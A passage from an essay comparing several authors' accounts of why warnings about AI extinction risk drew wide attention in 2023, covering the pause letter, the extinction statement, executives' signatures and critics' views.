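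Yet warnings had already spread widely without them. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and Hassabis told Mallaby that he had objected because a pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world joined. Even without them, the extinction statement would still have had Hinton and Bengio, along with politicians such as the California congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, whom Heaven names among its supporters.

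The executives' signatures probably made little difference to Britain's decision, since Sunak met them before the statement came out. If they had also refused to discuss the danger with officials, the effect could have been much larger. Keeping their names off the statement would have changed the argument about it more than the amount of attention it received. Critics would have found it harder to call the warning a marketing trick or an attempt to shape regulation, but those accusations also kept the statement in the news.

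### Where the accounts disagree

Some of these disputes are factual, and better records could settle them. Release plans from Anthropic and Google would show how soon another chatbot might have appeared without ChatGPT. Investors' internal documents might reveal whether, as Olson suggests, talk of extinction persuaded anyone to invest in AI.

In other cases the authors are answering different questions. Hao emphasizes money, but she is mainly explaining how the idea became prominent inside the AI industry before 2023. Krueger emphasizes the models because he is explaining why researchers who had heard the argument for years began to take it seriously. Both accounts could be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Olson asks why governments listened to one group of critics more than another, and neither account rules out her explanation.

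Bender and Hanna disagree with the safety community more fundamentally, about whether AI risk deserved the attention it got in 2023. Scroll, an Indian news site, summarises their view that people who promise a paradise from AI and people who predict doom share an almost religious faith in the technology. They think the attention was a mistake that needs explaining, while Krueger thinks the mistake was the years of neglect before it. Who is right depends on how dangerous AI is, which a history of who funded whom can't settle.
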